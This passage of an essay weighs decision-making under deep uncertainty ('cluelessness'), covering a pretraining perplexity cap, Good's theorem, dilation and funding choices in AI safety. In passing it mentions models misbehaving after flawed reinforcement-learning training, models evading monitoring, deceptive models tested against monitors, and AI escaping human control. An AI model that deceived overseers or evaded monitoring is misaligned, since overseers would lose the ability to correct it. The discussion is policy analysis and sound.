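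If this result holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially because companies under a limit would concentrate on the methods still open to them, which is Kaplan's third point. So far the evidence shows only that a limit would have a small effect. It would do harm only if the resulting change in how companies train their models created more danger than the slower pretraining removed.

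Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may be more likely to make AI behave in ways people don't intend. According to the same Chinese report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is useful evidence about where misbehaviour comes from, but it doesn't show how far companies would shift towards reinforcement learning under a limit, or how much more dangerous the resulting models would be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a related worry from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

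Two days before Kaplan replied, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover examined a simple version of the limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They agree that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, but the model could still be extremely capable. They expect outside auditors to notice obvious tricks like this one, though subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

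They also expect an overhang. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from fully using, and could advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke it. Other developers could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the delay did good. They think reinforcement learning might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher even under the limit, but count this as a reason to add further restrictions. They think the limit would still be better than nothing, because it would set a standard that people could improve.

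A rough calculation shows what the sign depends on. On Ivanov's figures, 6.9 of the 13.3 points gained each year come from improvements after pretraining, which leaves 6.4 from pretraining. Suppose that each point gained after pretraining is k times as dangerous as a point gained from pretraining, and that a limit makes progress after pretraining m times as fast. Without the limit, the danger added each year is 6.4 + 6.9k. With it, the danger added is 6.9km. The limit therefore does harm if

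k(m − 1) > 6.4/6.9 ≈ 0.93

If both kinds of progress are equally dangerous, the limit does harm only if progress after pretraining speeds up by at least 93%, enough to replace all the progress lost from pretraining. If progress after pretraining is twice as dangerous, a speed-up of about 46% is enough. The calculation ignores overhang, which would count against the limit, and any benefit from setting a first standard, which would count in its favour.

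Nobody has measured k or m. Anthropic's experience with flawed training environments suggests that k is greater than 1, but doesn't show by how much. Ivanov's models came out when no limit was in force, so they can't show how companies would respond to one. A funder deciding whether to campaign for the limit could reasonably think values on both sides of the threshold are plausible. But both quantities concern the next few years, unlike the value of a rogue AI's future, and companies could help estimate them by publishing how much they spend on each stage of training and which stage their incidents trace back to.

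Kaplan doesn't argue that a limit would do more harm than good. He recommends also tracking how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Limits based on those measures would be harder for companies to get around through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues also want restrictions beyond perplexity, so they and Kaplan would probably be more confident in a broader agreement than in a limit on perplexity alone.

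## Whether learning and capacity-building escape cluelessness

Many people who worry about cluelessness resort to learning more or waiting. A funder who can't tell whether a limit on perplexity would help, for example, can pay for research or keep her money until the answer is clearer. Bostrom's remedies include more analysis and a civilization that deliberates more wisely. His signposts include growth of the effective altruism movement, which he said looked "robustly good", and more international peace and cooperation. He thought humanity might want more insight and coordination before it acquires certain powerful technologies.

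Greaves and MacAskill call research and saving "meta" options. Suppose nobody yet knows of a project that helps the far future more than bed nets help people now, but more information would very probably reveal one. Paying for that information could do more good than buying bed nets, provided that later governments or donors act on it.

A society could also set up a fund that pays out only when a good enough opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill cite an average real return of about 7% a year on risky investments between 1870 and 2015. Even a 90% chance that some government misuses the fund within a century is a risk of only about 2% a year. They conclude that a critic must show both that every current option is useless for the far future and that nobody will ever find a better one.

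That is a lot to ask of a critic who thinks people can't affect the far future. But a critic who thinks people can affect it, without knowing in which direction, can raise the same doubt about research and saving. *Quick takeaways from Griffes' Doing good while clueless* raises a similar objection to a longer list of supposedly safe options, including better foresight and governance. Griffes compares humanity to space travellers with an incomplete map, and *Quick takeaways* replies that there may be no map.

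### Free evidence with precise credences

The value of learning is easy to calculate for someone with precise credences. The funder with a fragile credence of 55%, and 100 units at stake either way, could raise the expected value of her choice from +10 to +25 by studying before she decided.

The extra 15 units come entirely from her being able to turn the project down. If she funded it whether the study made it look worth +50 or −30, the average would be +10, the same as before the study.

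The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. If Eₖ are the possible findings and Aⱼ the available acts, then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EV(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EV(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing an act in advance. Learning can't be worse, because the learner can always do what she would have done anyway.

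Evidence is free in Good's sense only if getting it leaves the available acts and the value of their outcomes unchanged. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe someone who hears who the murderer is just before reading *Murder on the Orient Express*. She pays nothing for the information, but it isn't free in Good's sense because it spoils the book. Much of the dispute about altruistic research is over whether the research meets this condition.

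### When evidence makes a credence less precise

Good's theorem assumes precise credences, and Bradley and Steele show how it fails without them. In their example, two urns, X and Y, contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but a woman has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. If a fraction b of the marbles in X are black, then 1 − b of those in Y are black. The average is 1/2 whatever b is, so her credence that the marble is black is exactly 1/2.

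Then she learns that the coin selected X. Her credence in black now depends on b, so it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. It would have widened just as much if the coin had selected Y. Philosophers call this dilation. She knew in advance that the evidence would make her credence less precise.

Now suppose she can bet on the draw, winning 3 units if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. The bet's expected value is +1 before she learns how the coin landed, and anything from −1 to +3 afterwards.

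If she follows the maxmin rule (which Bradley and Steele call gamma-maximin), she will refuse the bet once she learns how the coin landed, because its lowest expected value is then negative. She foresees this, so she values learning at 0 and staying ignorant at +1. She will therefore give up any amount below 1 unit to stay ignorant.

Maximality is more lenient. After she learns the result, it permits her either to bet or to refuse, and she can't predict which she will do. Learning is worth between −0.5 and +1.5 on the function that puts all the black marbles in X, depending on her later choices, and ignorance is worth +1. She is therefore permitted either to learn the result or to pay a small sum to avoid it.

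Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never *requires* avoiding free evidence, and say that the same holds for the rule Mogensen calls the liberal rule. For every function in the representor, the later choices that maximality permits include those the function recommends, and Good's theorem applies to those choices. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better. They therefore give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational, and say only that a good rule should never require it.

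This is little comfort to an altruist who wants one thing she can be sure is worth doing, because maximality only permits her to study the project, just as it permits her to fund it or not. But imprecise credences don't always make learning optional. Suppose her credence that the project will help ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, and the study will move the whole range up or down by 0.2 with equal probability. She will fund the project if the range becomes 0.65–0.85 and refuse if it becomes 0.25–0.45. On every credence function in her set, studying first is between 5 and 20 units better than the best immediate choice, so maximality requires her to study.

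If her credence instead ranges from 0.35 to 0.75, bad news lowers it to between 0.15 and 0.55. That range doesn't settle whether to fund the project, so the study becomes optional. The case for doing the study depends on whether its evidence would be strong enough to decide the later choice. DiGiovanni said in August 2026 that people with far more evidence and better concepts might be able to compare some actions impartially, but that getting there seems very hard. In his July *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer thread, he attributed our cluelessness mostly to theory that nobody has developed yet. If he is right, research could eventually end it, but altruists would first have to do a great deal of that research, which would have effects of its own.

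### The side effects of learning

DiGiovanni objects to capacity-building because of those effects. He distinguishes ambitious work, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI development, from quieter options, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively. Ambitious work aims to give good values more power over the future. But that power has many sources, and strengthening one may weaken others. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democracy but also make AI more likely to escape human control.

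Saving money and looking for better projects can also backfire. If someone saves her money for a better opportunity, others may copy her and fail to fund something urgent and valuable. If she spends an evening looking for robust projects instead of reading about virtue ethics, different ideas will be on her mind later, and she may choose a worse project. In a passage quoted in an EA Forum discussion, DiGiovanni accepts that these examples may sound like "hand-wringing nitpicks", but he thinks they sound that way because people give special weight to the effects they intend.

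In the example with the narrower range, the study was 5 to 20 units better than choosing at once. If its side effects could be worth anything from −10 to +10, the advantage becomes −5 to +30. Maximality then no longer requires the study, because the side effects need to outweigh the value of the information on only one function. Longtermists can't dismiss these side effects as small, since by their own estimates a tiny change in extinction risk is worth many lives.

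The result is more encouraging on Vinding's graded measure, where a range of −5 to +30 scores about 0.71 out of 1. His competition essay recommended research and flexible resources for a similar reason. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, quote Clifton, who doubts that anyone can draw the boundaries of such ranges clearly enough to say even that one option is better to some degree.

Another competition entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026), compares committing to option A now with learning more and then choosing. The later self can still pick A, so she will pick either A or something she ranks at least as high. We can therefore know that learning first is better without knowing what she will learn. The argument requires that learning not remove any options and that it not have large consequences of its own. DiGiovanni objects that the second condition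 fails. The argument also assumes that the later self can rank her options, which she may not be able to do after dilation.

### Whether impartial aims are a special case

On 21 August 2026, K. Kirdan objected in the same EA Forum discussion that cluelessness this pervasive is hard to believe. Agents with very different goals usually benefit from learning and gaining resources, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Kirdan is sympathetic to imprecise credences and acknowledges dilation and the downsides of knowledge. But learning works much the same way in every field, and Kirdan sees no reason why "magical demons" should appear only when the learner wants to help everyone.

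DiGiovanni's view can explain the difference without appealing to demons, because an impartial altruist has to count side effects that a chess player studying openings can ignore. But it doesn't follow that the sign of those effects is unclear. If the altruist spends an hour reading instead of resting, most of the remote effects seem to be matched by equally plausible opposite effects, as they are when someone helps an old lady across the road. Kirdan's objection is convincing for this kind of private study, but much less convincing for founding an institute.

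DiGiovanni doesn't make an exception even for private study. Michael St Jules asked him whether he had ever done anything he had impartial reason to prefer, such as thinking a little longer about how a project might backfire, or breathing. On 1 September he answered that he thought not, because the unintended effects are much larger than the intended ones, and he cited a paper arguing that simple cluelessness doesn't exist.

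Vasco Grilo asked DiGiovanni about killing the hundred people best placed to reduce this uncertainty instead of giving them $10 million. DiGiovanni took the same view of this as he does of killing one's family.

*The learning trap* (2026), an essay that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote for the competition, uses simulations to defend learning by doing. In the first simulation, agents chose among ten projects of unknown value and saw noisy results. An agent that stayed idle until some project was clearly better than nothing never acted in 300 runs, because it never gained evidence. Another agent with the same imprecise credences picked at random among the permissible options and did as well as an agent with precise credences. But when the agents got no feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

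The essay's last model gives an agent T steps. She can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit a step or try an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new field is worth 2 units a step. Otherwise she loses 50 units and returns to the familiar field. Exploring is better if p is above 51/(T + 51), which is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500. An agent whose credence ranges from 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore explore if she has 500 steps, even under maximality.

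DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, and that nobody knows T. In this model, a credence as low as 0.15 makes exploring worthwhile only if T is above 289. He added that the model's agent learns everything relevant as soon as she enters the new field, whereas real exploration may reveal a few considerations and miss others that determine the sign. The problem with T is especially serious for AI, because someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may have little time to use what she learns. The model also limits the loss from a mistake to 50 units, but a mistake about extinction risk could leave nobody to learn from it.

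### Research, training and delay in AI safety

For AI safety, it helps to separate the information a project produces from its influence on other people. Suppose a funder pays for an experiment on whether a monitoring method catches deceptive models. If she uses the result only to decide her next grant, it is close to free evidence in Good's sense. If she publishes it, developers may fix a weakness or feel safe enough to release a more capable system sooner.

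Keeping research findings secret limits their value, because they are valuable only when they improve decisions. A private result can improve the funder's own grants, but Greaves and MacAskill's large estimates of the value of research depend on governments and other donors using it. Wider use increases the good a finding can do, but it also makes the total effect harder to predict.

Training new researchers is mostly a form of influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of a programme's 100 graduates do useful safety work and 20 take jobs that speed up AI. The programme does harm overall if each of the 20 does more than four times as much harm as each of the 80 does good. The organisers can find out where their graduates work, but they can't observe that ratio of harm to good. Early warnings about AI recruited people to safety research and, by Altman's account, also helped to start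 OpenAI.

"Delay" can mean that a funder waits or that the whole AI industry pauses. An industry-wide pause might give researchers time to learn a great deal, but it would also change who leads AI development, so its sign depends on much more than the value of what they learn.

A funder who waits has far less influence on others, but she may wait too long. At a return of 7% a year, $1 million grows to about $1.97 million in ten years. If there is more than about a 49% chance that the important decisions about AI will have been made by then, saving does less expected good than spending now. This assumes that a dollar is equally useful at either time and that spending now does good. If the funder doesn't know whether it does, she loses less by waiting, because she can still spend the money on bed nets if the question about AI never becomes clearer.

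According to DiGiovanni's June summary, if the fallback of research and saving is justified without arbitrary guesses and other projects are not, altruists should choose it over the popular projects that depend on such guesses. A funder who defends her grants by saying that learning is always worthwhile would then have to stop funding much of the work she now supports for its direct effects.
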